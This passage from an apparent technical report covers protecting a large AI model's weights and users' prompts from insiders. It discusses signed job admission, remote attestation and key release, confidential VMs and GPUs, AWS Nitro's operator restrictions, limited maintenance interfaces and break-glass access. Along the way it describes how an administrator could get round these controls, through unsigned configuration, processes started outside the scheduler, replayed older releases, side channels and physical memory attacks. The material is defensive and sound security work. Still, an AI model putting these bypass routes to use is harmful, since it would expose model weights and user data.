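| Weight file | Approved hash | Not covered | Passes |
| Log destination | An outside server | Not covered | Fails |
| Result | | The job starts and sends prompts to the outside server | The scheduler refuses the job |

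The job passes the binary-only check, as it should, because the program is the one the company reviewed, but it fails the wider check. The approver's signature covers the old destination, and the administrator does not have the key to sign a new one. The system also logs the refusal, including who submitted the job and which field they changed.

The administrator could try to make the same change somewhere the signature does not cover. If the specification refers to a ConfigMap by name, the log destination may be in that separate object, which needs its own signature. The administrator could also keep the name "company-log-server" but change the network address it resolves to. To prevent this, the inference server should verify the log server's certificate before sending anything. The signed configuration should specify which certificate authority the inference server trusts.

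The administrator could also submit the change for review and hope that nobody questions it. Reviewers can easily miss a one-line change among 300 lines of routine edits. The review tool could highlight the few fields that control where data goes and require a second approval when one of them changes.

### How these checks fail and what would show it

An attacker can use an exception to get a change through without breaking any rule. SLSA gives the example of a company that requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it identifies by the .md file extension. An attacker can avoid that requirement by naming a malicious program help.md. SLSA recommends removing such exceptions. Some are harder to give up, such as BAB's emergency override, which lets a developer run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer has to give a reason. BAB logs the details with a reference to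 a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. If the job keeps running, the daily check should report it again. On a Kubernetes cluster that uses Kyverno, exceptions are separate objects, so the company can raise an alarm when someone creates one.

A reviewer who approves without reading is hard to detect because the change has a valid approval and the job passes every later check. SLSA lists this among the threats it does not currently address, along with collusion and changes designed to look harmless. Adding more reviewers, or more senior ones, makes collusion harder, but with diminishing returns. The review history shows who approved which version and when, so a company could flag a long change approved within seconds, or two people who approve only each other's work. These signs will produce false alarms, so it would also help to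 have a third person reread a random sample of approved changes.

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. Reviewers of the source would have seen nothing wrong. If the same happened to a company that relies on provenance, the platform could sign a false record with its genuine key, and the scheduler would accept the program. Build 3 makes this harder for someone who can only submit builds, but it still requires trusting the platform's administrators. A second build on an independent platform could reveal the tampering, because the two programs would have different hashes. This works only if the same source produces an identical file every time, which is difficult to arrange for some software, and if the attacker hasn't compromised both platforms. Otherwise, the company has to rely on records of who logged in to the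 build platform and what they changed, and should store them outside the platform.

The remaining gap is that a host administrator can bypass the scheduler. Someone with root access can log in to the inference host and start the approved server by hand, with the outside log destination as an argument. IPE allows this because the program comes from the signed image, and the admission controller never receives a job to check. On Borg, a process started this way would have no certificate from the central controller, so other services should refuse to give it data. However, root may be able to take the certificate of a job already running on that host. Google Cloud warns its Kubernetes customers that even its confidential machines do not protect a workload from authorised users with access to the host, and advises them to restrict remote logins, shells inside containers and debugging on the host.

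To detect processes started outside the scheduler, the host can record every program it starts and send each entry to a machine that its administrators do not control. That machine compares the entries with the scheduler's list of jobs and raises an alarm if a process has no matching job. The weight store's access log should show reads only when a job starts, so it provides a second check. However, that log will show nothing unusual if the weights are already on the host's drive.

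## Releasing model keys only to machines that prove what they run

If an inference host's drive stores the 400 GB weight file unencrypted, anyone with root access can read it without going through the scheduler. A company can instead store the file only in encrypted form and keep the 32-byte decryption key elsewhere. A key release service sends the key to a machine only after checking a signed hardware report on the software the machine has loaded. This check is called remote attestation.

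### From a challenge to a key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the exchange for a model that runs in a virtual machine. With the cryptography filled in, an exchange of this kind usually has seven steps:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the hardware records hashes of the software as it loads. A small attestation program in the image creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and asks the service for the model key.
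2. The service replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The attestation program passes the nonce and its public key to the hardware. The hardware puts them in a report with the recorded hashes, firmware versions and security settings, and signs the report with a key that stays inside the chip.
4. The service checks the signature, follows the chip's certificate back to the manufacturer, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked it.
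5. The service compares the report with its policy, which lists acceptable hashes, versions and settings.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key with the public key from the report and sends it.
7. The attestation program decrypts the model key, and the inference program uses it to decrypt the weights in memory.

The report has roughly this form, where M is the set of hashes, V the versions and settings, N the nonce, P the public key and H a hash function:

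report = Sig(M || V || H(N || P))

If an administrator edits M to hide a changed program, the report's signature no longer verifies. The nonce prevents the administrator from replaying an old report, as it does when a verifier reads a TPM. The administrator could also forward the service's challenge to an approved machine and return that machine's genuine report. The service would accept the report but encrypt the model key with the approved machine's public key, so the administrator's own machine could not decrypt the key.

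The hashes describe the machine as it started, so if an intruder breaks in later, the machine still has the key. A stricter policy also affects only later key requests, so a company that withdraws an image has to shut down the machines already running it.

### Who decides after the host administrator

With attestation, root can still copy the encrypted model file and request the key, but a policy stored on another machine determines whether the key is released. Anyone who can edit that policy has the power root used to have. They could add the hash of an image that includes a program for copying the model, and machines running that image would pass every later check. If the same engineer runs the hosts and the key release service, attestation adds very little protection.

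NVIDIA's flow places the keys and the policy in a key management system on the customer's premises. A model provider that does not trust the customer's staff therefore needs to know who administers that system and the machine it runs on. In the Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator and the software supplier register the reference values, the known-good hashes that the service compares with each report. An operator who could change those values single-handedly could approve their own image. An inspector should ask for the names of everyone who can change the policy or the reference values, or export a key.

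The model also cannot start without the key release service, so if the service is down when a thousand hosts restart, none of them can load the weights. Running several instances of the service in different places is a much better way to prevent this than keeping a copy of the key on the hosts.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Attestation alone does not stop a hypervisor operator from reading the key in the virtual machine's memory after it arrives. Confidential virtual machines, which AMD supports with SEV-SNP and Intel with TDX, prevent this because the processor encrypts their memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hardware also detects when a host corrupts this memory, remaps it or restores old contents.

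The model spends most of its time on the GPUs, so NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to them.

| Where the data is | Protection from the host |
|---|---|
| Main memory of the virtual machine | The processor encrypts it |
| Link between processor and GPU | The driver encrypts the data before placing it in a shared buffer that the host can read |
| Commands to the GPU | They travel over an encrypted channel |
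| GPU memory | The GPU keeps the host out of a protected region |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs | Blackwell GPUs encrypt it; the older Hopper GPUs do not in their multi-GPU mode |
| Disk and outside network | The guest has to encrypt the data itself |

The difference in NVLink protection affects large models. Hopper's single-GPU mode, as NVIDIA describes it, gives each confidential virtual machine one GPU, which has too little memory for 400 GB of weights. To use several Hopper GPUs, the operator must use Protected PCIe mode. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic in that mode, but adds that equipment for reading this proprietary link is probably hard to get. That difficulty offers some protection against an opportunistic technician, but less against an intelligence service.

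The processor's report contains no information about the GPU's firmware, so the key release service needs evidence on both. Otherwise a host could attach a GPU whose confidential mode is off to a genuine confidential virtual machine. Fortanix, which sells key management software, checks the two reports separately and combines the results in one certificate. The GPU's evidence comes from a root of trust on the chip, which NVIDIA added with the Hopper generation, along with measured boot.

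The verifier often leaves part of this work to the manufacturers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a verifier that sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service and can send processor evidence to Intel's. NVIDIA also runs services that supply reference measurements and certificate status. An operator without an internet connection has to store the reference measurements in advance. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the underlying GPU systems as proprietary, with few detailed specifications, so outsiders have difficulty examining them and customers have to trust much of the design.

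The host administrator can still turn the machine off, block its network, refuse to start the virtual machine, or start a different image. They can also watch how much data goes in and out and when. None of this reveals the weights directly, but confidential computing does not guarantee that the service stays available.

Memory encryption does not protect the weights from root inside the virtual machine, because the processor decrypts the memory for everything that runs there. An engineer who can log in there as root can read the weights as easily as if the memory were unencrypted. Protecting the weights therefore depends as much on what the virtual machine's image contains and who can log in to it as on the hardware.

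### NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models

NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (last updated in June 2026) describes a design for running one company's secret model on another company's servers. Its *Trust & Threat Model* chapter lists what each party controls and what it should never receive.

| Party | Controls | Should not have |
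|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The image, the encrypted weights and the policy for releasing their key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer that owns the data | What data goes in, who may use the service, what the logs keep | Readable weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, storage and the launch of the virtual machine | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
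| Confidential-computing software supplier | Attestation client, measurement tools and parts of the image's start-up code | Production model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, policy settings and the key store | Administration of hosts or virtual machines, by default |

An AI company that serves its own model could give these roles to separate teams. The design then limits the company's own administrators, as long as no team can secretly take over another's role.

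NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a small image that contains the inference server, the attestation client, start-up code, GPU libraries, certificate setup and health checks. SSH and interactive login are disabled, and emergency login needs separate approval. Changing the boot loader, kernel, drivers, inference server or relevant configuration changes the measurements, so the machine cannot receive the key until someone approves the new values. Temporary decrypted files stay in storage inside the guest, and the guest deletes them at shutdown.

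If the log destination is set inside the measured image, an administrator who changes it loses access to the key. If the virtual machine instead reads the setting from the network after it starts, an administrator can send prompts to the wrong server without changing the measurements. The company should therefore put the setting in the image, or have the image accept only signed settings.

NVIDIA states what the design does not cover:

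- a malicious image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key release service
- side channels and physical attacks
- denial of service

The first exclusion should worry customers more than model providers. A provider could put code in the image that sends prompts elsewhere, and attestation would still confirm that the machine was running that image. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on network paths and logging rules, and says high-assurance deployments may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

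NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version of this key release that uses Fortanix's attestation and key services. Each test server had two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs with about 96 GB of memory each, together enough for the 400 GB model. The host runs no NVIDIA driver and passes the GPUs directly to the guest, so root on the host loses one of the usual ways to use them.

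The same document shows that support for the technology was still incomplete. The standard packages in Ubuntu 24.04 could not host AMD or Intel confidential virtual machines. Ubuntu added host support for AMD's in version 25.04 and for Intel's in 25.10. NVIDIA's list of supported GPU platforms includes the B200 but not the B300, so an owner of the DGX B300 should get written confirmation from NVIDIA before relying on this design.

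### Amazon's attestable images

NVIDIA's design treats the infrastructure operator as untrusted. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead designed its approach for customers who trust the cloud and want to exclude their own staff. In September 2025, it launched attestation for EC2, its virtual server service (AWS, 2025). Customers could already remove their administrators' access to a server, but they could not verify that a given server had that configuration.

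AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains the procedure. The customer builds an Attestable AMI, a machine image that comes with reference measurements of its software and configuration. A server started from this image has a TPM provided by Amazon, called NitroTPM, which signs a document containing the server's actual measurements. Amazon's key service compares these with the reference measurements and allows use of the key only if they match. It encrypts its response with a public key from the signed document, as in step six above.

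AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers to build the image as follows:

- Remove every form of interactive access.
- Include only trusted software.
- Block unwanted connections with a firewall inside the server.
- Make all storage and file systems read-only.
- Accept only authenticated, authorised and logged requests.

The customer is responsible for all of this. A matching measurement proves only that the server runs the expected image, which may still have a login that someone forgot to remove. An inspector therefore has to examine the image as well as the attestation result.

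Security also depends on which measurements the key service checks. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, register 4 records the boot program, which contains hashes that stop any other software from loading. One value therefore identifies all the code that the server will run. Under AWS's sample policy, the key service requires an exact value for register 4, a named server role, and all zeros in register 12, which shows that nobody added kernel options.

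Omitting register 12 caused a real weakness: someone could change the kernel's command line while register 4 stayed the same. To prevent this, a security advisory reproduced by Miggo, a security company, gives two options to users of an Amazon tool that calculates reference measurements. Those with versions before 1.1.0 are told to add the zero value for register 12 to their key policies, or to turn on Secure Boot and check register 7.

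The arrangement doesn't limit Amazon, which supplies both the NitroTPM and the key service. It relies on the design of Amazon's Nitro hosts, which AWS says gives its staff no way to log in or read customers' memory. It also doesn't limit a customer's account administrator who can rewrite the key policy, so permission to change the policy should belong to someone who can't publish images.

### Three requests for the 400 GB file

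Suppose the company's current inference image is release 12. Release 9 has a flaw that lets a specially written prompt run commands inside the virtual machine. The company signed both releases with the same signing key. Three machines ask for the key that decrypts the weight file. The table compares three ways to write the policy for releasing that decryption key.

| Request | Exact hash of release 12 | Any image with the company's signature | Company's signature and release 10 or later |
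|---|---|---|---|
| Release 12 | Key released | Key released | Key released |
| Release 12 with a debugging shell added | Refused | Refused, unless someone signed it | Refused, unless someone signed it |
| Release 9 | Refused | Key released | Refused |

In the first request, the processor and GPU reports match, so the service sends the key. The host administrator who started the machine never sees the key.

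In the second, an engineer has added a shell to the image to log in and investigate a fault. This changes the image's hash, so the old signature is no longer valid for it. The shell would also let the engineer read the decrypted weights. As with IPE policies for test machines, debugging images need a separate signing key. Otherwise, both signature policies could accept this image.

AMD and Intel both allow a host to start a confidential virtual machine in a debugging mode that lets the hypervisor read its memory. The approved image's hash can stay the same, but the attestation report shows the setting. The key-release policy has to explicitly reject this mode and its GPU equivalent.

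The minimum version is there to block requests like the third. Release 9 is genuine and unaltered, but without that minimum, the host administrator could start it, wait for it to receive the key, and then exploit its flaw to copy the weights from inside, even with memory encryption working correctly.

Requiring an exact hash also stops the old release, but the policy must change with every update. During a rollout, the policy must accept both the old and new hashes, and someone has to remember to remove the old one afterwards. A minimum version is easier to maintain, as long as the company's signature covers the version number. AMD's report has a field for a guest's security version, which the signer fixes in advance. On Amazon's service, a policy that checks only register 7 resembles the middle column of the table, since register 7 identifies the Secure Boot keys and lists rather than a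 particular image.

The firmware also needs a minimum version. In 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw in which the processor did not properly check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, quotes AMD's warning that a local administrator could use this flaw to break the confidentiality and integrity of a SEV-SNP guest. On an unpatched host, even a flawless image would have been exposed to the administrator it was meant to exclude. The attestation report shows whether the host has the fixed firmware. AMD lists a minimum SNP security version of 24 for its Milan processors and 23 for Genoa, so a fleet with both needs a separate minimum for each.

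The minimum firmware version has to keep rising as new flaws are found. In February 2026, AMD listed another firmware flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor damage the integrity of a guest's memory (AMD, 2026). As with revoking a boot loader, raising the minimum before every host has the update would leave some hosts unable to load the model. If the company waits, an administrator can pick a host that still has the flaw. Updating spare hosts first and moving the model to them would keep the wait short.

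### What confidential computing costs

Published measurements of the loss in throughput, the amount of work a machine completes in a given time, range from almost nothing to about 40%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% for language models on an H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on an H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected performance, although the larger of its two models reached capacity with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

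Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found a much worse result. They used a single H100 to serve three models of 7–8 billion parameters in turn, loading each one when requests for it arrived. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so the protection reduced it by 31–41%. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting the models at every load.

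Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 study is the most detailed. It compares the same server with protection on and off, using Intel TDX and up to eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent confirmation would be welcome. They do publish their bad results along with the good ones.

| GPUs | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% lower throughput |
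| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long replies | 1.5% lower throughput |
| 8 | The same | About 3% lower throughput |
| 8 | The same model with short replies | 14% lower throughput |
| 8 | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 13% longer |
| 8 | The same training with 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |
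| 8 | Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its weights at a time | Each step takes 11% longer |

The GPU computes at almost full speed, and the delay comes from communication. One cause is the encrypted command channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction the processor sends to the GPU. In one test, a server sent about 185 instructions per step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Recording the instructions in advance and sending them as one batch removes most of the delay.

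Unmodified software can also leave the GPU idle while it waits for each new piece of text to cross the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid moved this copying into a separate worker, but the change was not yet standard in the serving software they tested. An operator who turns on confidential mode without this change may lose a third of the machine's capacity. To serve the traffic of 1,000 ordinary hosts, a company would need about 31 extra hosts if each lost 3% of its capacity, and nearly 540 if each lost 35%.

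Loading is also slower, but this hardly matters for a model that stays on the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a protected GPU at about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Each GPU's 50 GB share of the 400 GB model would take 5 to 14 seconds to load instead of one, if all eight GPUs load at the same time and storage is fast enough. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

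Engineers also lose detailed profiling and precise timing on a protected GPU, which NVIDIA disables because they could leak information about its memory. To keep the service fast, they have to rely on overall throughput and measurements taken inside the guest. The kernel's confidentiality mode has the same trade-off, and engineers will request exceptions here too.

For training, the slowdown depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. In the usual data-parallel method, every GPU works on different examples, and all of them combine their results after each step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) traces the slowdown to encrypting and authenticating these exchanges, and suggests changing how much data each exchange carries. A 13% slowdown adds almost four days to a 30-day training run.

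The eight-GPU figures are not a reliable guide to a large training cluster. Confidential mode blocks the direct path that normally carries data between a network card and GPU memory, so data for a GPU in another server has to go through both servers' processors and the slow encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs across many servers. A newer standard called TDISP would let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly inside the protected boundary, but their test system did not yet support it.

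### Side channels, flawed guests and physical access

A side channel reveals a secret indirectly, for example through a program's timing or pattern of memory use. Hypervisor operators are well placed to observe these signs because they control the hardware the guest runs on. The *SNPeek* paper, which presents a toolkit for measuring such leaks, reports that they remain visible to a malicious hypervisor on production AMD servers. In its response, AMD classed the techniques as already known and outside its threat model, and pointed to features of its Zen 5 processors that help.

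At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, a side channel would need about 100 years to leak the 400 GB of weights, but only a quarter of a second to leak the 256-bit key that decrypts them. The code that handles the key therefore needs the most care. Its running time and pattern of memory use should not depend on the key, and it should erase the key once the weights are in place. Users' prompts are also small, so they are harder to protect than the weights.

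Exploiting a flaw in the guest is a more practical attack. The inference server processes text from untrusted users, and a bug in its code could let one of them run commands inside the guest, where the weights are decrypted. Attestation would still succeed because the approved program would still be running. A firewall inside the image that allows replies only to the company's gateway would make it much harder to get the weights out.

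Physical access is the most disputed limit. According to SecurityWeek, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of current AMD and Intel processors, so attestation, including NVIDIA's for GPUs, no longer proves that such a machine keeps data confidential. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepted that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data but planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise kept its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

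The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. The manufacturers' documents did exclude physical attacks, so a careful buyer had notice. But many customers want confidential computing because somebody else owns the building, and for them the exclusion removes much of the product's value. Manufacturers may still release mitigations for attacks they consider out of scope, as AMD did in December 2025 for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

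A company can reduce this risk by recording the identity of each processor and GPU when it arrives, and releasing keys only to recorded chips in buildings where it trusts the physical security. A valid certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is or who has had physical access to it. Before a technician unplugs a server to send it out for repair, the company should remove the server's chips from the list.

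## Replacing administrator login with a limited maintenance interface

An engineer who can log in as root where the model runs can get to the decrypted weights despite attestation and memory encryption, so a company that wants to prevent this has to remove the login. Its production image contains no shell (the program that accepts typed commands), remote login server or debugger. Engineers instead send requests to a maintenance service, which performs a short list of operations and records who requested each one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, similarly has no remote shell.

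A maintenance service lets an engineer do only what the company has chosen to allow, whereas a shell lets an engineer do anything the company has not managed to block. An oversight in designing the service therefore usually makes some legitimate task impossible until somebody adds it. Engineers will complain about a missing task, but they rarely complain about a permission that is too broad.

### What operators still need to do

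The list has to cover the ordinary work of running a cluster, or engineers will ask for their shells back within a week.

| Operation | What the operator supplies | What a careless version would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Drain a host, so that it finishes its current requests and gets no new ones | Host name | Draining every host and taking the service offline |
| Restart | Host name | Starting the host from other media |
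| Update | Number of an approved release | Installing an old release with a known flaw |
| Collect health data | Host name and a choice from fixed readings | Reading any file on the host |
| Diagnose a failed GPU | Host name, GPU number and the name of a test | Copying GPU memory into the test report |

The interface should restrict the inputs to each operation as well as the operations themselves. If the health-data operation let an operator type the path of a log file, the operator could type the path of a decrypted weight file instead and get the weights, because the maintenance service needs high privileges to do its work. The service should therefore offer a fixed menu of logs and reject anything else.

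Crash reports carry a similar risk. When a program fails, engineers usually want a dump, a copy of its memory at that moment. A dump of the inference program could contain weights and users' prompts. Error codes, temperatures, memory-error counts and the names of the functions that were running reveal much less and are often enough to find the fault.

If a GPU on an eight-GPU host stops responding, the operator can read its error code, drain the host, run a memory test and restart the machine. If the GPU fails again, the operator takes the host out of service and sends it for repair. None of this needs a shell, because the operator only has to find out which part to replace.

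### How Amazon's Nitro System works

Nitro is the platform beneath Amazon's current EC2 virtual servers. On a conventional server, the main processors run customers' virtual machines alongside the software for storage, networking and management, and administrators log in to that same system. Amazon moved most of this software to separate small computers inside the server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the parts:

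- Nitro Cards handle storage, networking and control. Each has its own processor and signed firmware. The cards encrypt storage and network traffic, and the readable keys exist only in the cards' own memory.
- The Nitro Controller is the main card and the server's root of trust. All management commands reach the server through it. It authenticates and logs each request, and each of Amazon's management services can request only the operations it needs.
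- The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main circuit board and controls access to the firmware there. It holds the main processors and any management controller (BMC) in reset until the Nitro Controller has verified their firmware.
- The Nitro Hypervisor divides the processors and memory among virtual machines and assigns devices to them, including GPUs. It has no shell, no networking software and no general-purpose file system.

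To restart a virtual machine, an operator sends a request through Amazon's management services to the Nitro Controller, which passes a stop or start command to the hypervisor. The operator never connects to the main processors. An intruder who exploited a bug in the hypervisor would find few tools there, and any attempt to contact the Nitro cards from the hypervisor would fail and raise an alarm.

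The Security Chip matters most when a customer rents a whole machine without a hypervisor. The customer then has root directly on the hardware, and the chip stops them from making firmware changes that would remain for the next customer.

Administrators often log in to install updates. Amazon can replace the firmware on the cards, and even the whole hypervisor, while customers' virtual machines keep running. Elsewhere, having to choose between leaving a flaw unpatched and interrupting a customer often leads to exceptions.

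### What Amazon claims and whom it covers

AWS states that no person or system, including Amazon's most privileged operators, has any way to log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of an EC2 virtual machine, or read customer data on encrypted storage volumes. These operators can do maintenance only through authenticated and logged interfaces, none of which gives access to customer data.

Amazon, quoted in AWSInsider (2024), says the claim also covers data that customers send to its Trainium and Inferentia AI chips and to the GPUs in its P4, P5, G5 and G6 servers. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), Amazon has also written the restrictions on its operators into its service terms, so customers can rely on a contract as well as the system's design.

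Amazon promises less for its services as a whole. AWS says that "many" of its core systems give operators no technical means of reaching customer data, and it names EC2, its key management service and a few others. For other services, its staff may sometimes need access to systems that store or process customer data, under additional controls. A company that copies its weights from EC2 to another Amazon service should check which promise applies there.

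None of this restricts the customer's own administrators, who may still have root inside the virtual machine. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, presents Nitro Enclaves as an additional layer of protection against them. An enclave is an isolated environment that shares no memory or processor cores with the customer's main virtual machine. Alternatively, an AI company can build an attestable image with no login. Either way, the company has to limit its own administrators' access, as Amazon did on the host.

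### NCC Group's two reviews

Outsiders can't inspect a Nitro host, so Amazon commissioned NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, to review the design. It later commissioned a similar review of Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), its managed version of Kubernetes.

| | Nitro, 2023 | EKS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims examined | Seven | Eight |
| Evidence | Interviews with Amazon's engineers, documents and screen sharing | The same |
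| Hands-on testing | None | None |
| Conclusion | The design supports every claim | The design supports every claim |
| Main exclusions | The hypervisor, the cards, their firmware and physical security | The contents of the command list, accounts used by machines, and a detailed review of the software release process |

The first of the seven Nitro claims is that there is no way to log in to the host. Three others are that the administrative interfaces cannot access customer data on the host, that employees cannot read it on encrypted storage, and that they cannot read it in encrypted network traffic. The remaining three are that every use of those interfaces requires authentication and authorisation, that Amazon logs every use, and that hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service.

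*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the first report, gives some detail on how the interfaces work. An operator receives a digital token that is valid only for particular resources and expires quickly. Quotas limit how many machines the operator can affect in a given period, so that a malicious operator would do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The logs include failed requests, and the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls. The claim about stored data does not cover unencrypted storage volumes, which customers can still choose.

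The reviewers also say they cannot confirm whether Amazon built the system as designed. If a developer had left a debugging port open in a card's firmware, the design documents would probably not mention it, and this review would not have found it. Redford and Kuan support the claim about signed software partly by arguing that everyone involved has reasons to prevent unauthorised changes. That argument gives little assurance against a bribed or planted employee, whose incentives are different.

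In *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) examine the control plane, the machines that store a cluster's settings and assign its jobs. They confirm that the design gives Amazon's staff no interactive access to these machines and that changes to the internal interface need approval from more than one person. They also accept that this interface can't reach customers' content, because it allows only listed commands with listed arguments.

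However, Natesan and Leadbeater did not review the list itself, so customers still have to trust Amazon that no entry on it defeats the control. A single entry that printed an arbitrary file would do so, as would the careless log operation above. The review's definition of customer content also excludes resource names, tags and access rules, so a company should keep secret project names out of its job labels.

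The review contains even less about the GPU machines, which Kubernetes calls worker nodes. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, customers are responsible for configuring those machines unless they use one of two options that Amazon manages. An AI company's engineers may therefore have root access to every GPU host in a cluster, even though Amazon's engineers cannot log in to the cluster's control plane.

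The reviews are useful because an experienced outsider looked for a hidden route in each design and found none. A buyer who wants stronger evidence could ask for a test in which outside specialists get a real operator's credentials and try to reach a planted file.

### What the Nitro Isolation Engine proves

NCC Group did not assess the hypervisor, which must keep one customer's virtual machine from reading another's memory. In December 2025, Amazon announced a new component for this job, the Nitro Isolation Engine. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes it as a small program beneath the hypervisor that controls the processor's translation tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach.

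The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and where they run. But it no longer has the privileges to access their memory, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Instead, it must send requests to the Isolation Engine, which checks each one. A bug in the larger, more complicated hypervisor should therefore no longer expose a customer's data.

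Amazon used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties for every possible input. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four results:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never stops with a run-time error.
- The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

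The proof of confidentiality uses an idea called noninterference. Write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell two states of the machine, s and t, apart. Suppose one step of the system turns s into s′ and t into t′. The system has to satisfy this rule:

if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′

Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two machines that each have a private and a public register. The observer sees only the public one. With numbers filled in, the program sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1:

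| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Private register | 0 | 1 |
| Public register before the step | 0 | 0 |
| Public register after the step | 0 | 1 |

The observer could not tell the machines apart before the step but can afterwards, and so has learned the private value. For the 400 GB model, the rule means that changing one weight in the company's virtual machine must not change what another customer can observe. The proof allows an exception for information that a virtual machine is permitted to reveal.

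The proof does not yet cover everything the component does. Mulligan claimed in the announcement that all operations had been proved correct, with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines but describe narrower coverage: the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They plan to add the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs, so the proof does not yet cover the code that attaches a GPU to a virtual machine. This gap matters because a GPU can read and write main memory directly.

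The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler translates the Rust source code faithfully. A processor flaw that leaked memory would violate the hardware assumption. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would help them judge whether the specifications describe the protection customers expect.

InfoQ (2026) dates the general release to June 2026. The Isolation Engine runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, beginning with the general-purpose M9g and M9gd types. None of the GPU servers in Amazon's 2024 statement has the engine, so it does not yet protect the model while it runs on GPUs. The company could still use the engine for a key release service, which doesn't need a GPU.

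### A break-glass procedure for the inference host

Some faults will not show up in any test on the list. Suppose a host serving the 400 GB model produces garbled answers every few hours, although all its GPUs pass their checks. An engineer may need a shell to find out why. Break-glass access provides one in an emergency, and the company can arrange it so that the engineer never has a shell and the weights on the same machine:

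1. Remove the job and its keys. The scheduler drains the host and stops the inference program. The key release service takes the host's chips off its approved list. The host then shuts down fully, which clears the decrypted weights, and starts from a separate maintenance image that contains the shell.
2. Obtain two approvals. The request names the host, the fault and the time needed. Neither approver is the person asking, and one works outside the team that runs the hosts. The login gateway checks the approvals itself.
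3. Open a time-limited session. The credential works for one person on one host for one hour. The gateway closes the connection when the hour ends, because a limit that applied only at login would let a session stay open all night.
4. Record the session off the host. The gateway stores each command and its output on a system that the engineer cannot change.
5. Reinstall the machine. Automated tools restore the firmware, including the BMC's, wipe the drives and install the current release. The host's chips go back on the approved list only after it passes attestation.

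The separate image protects the key if someone forgets to remove the host's chips from the list in the first step. The maintenance image has the wrong hash, so the key release service does not send the key. The reinstallation is necessary even when the engineer is honest, because people leave test settings and temporary accounts behind.

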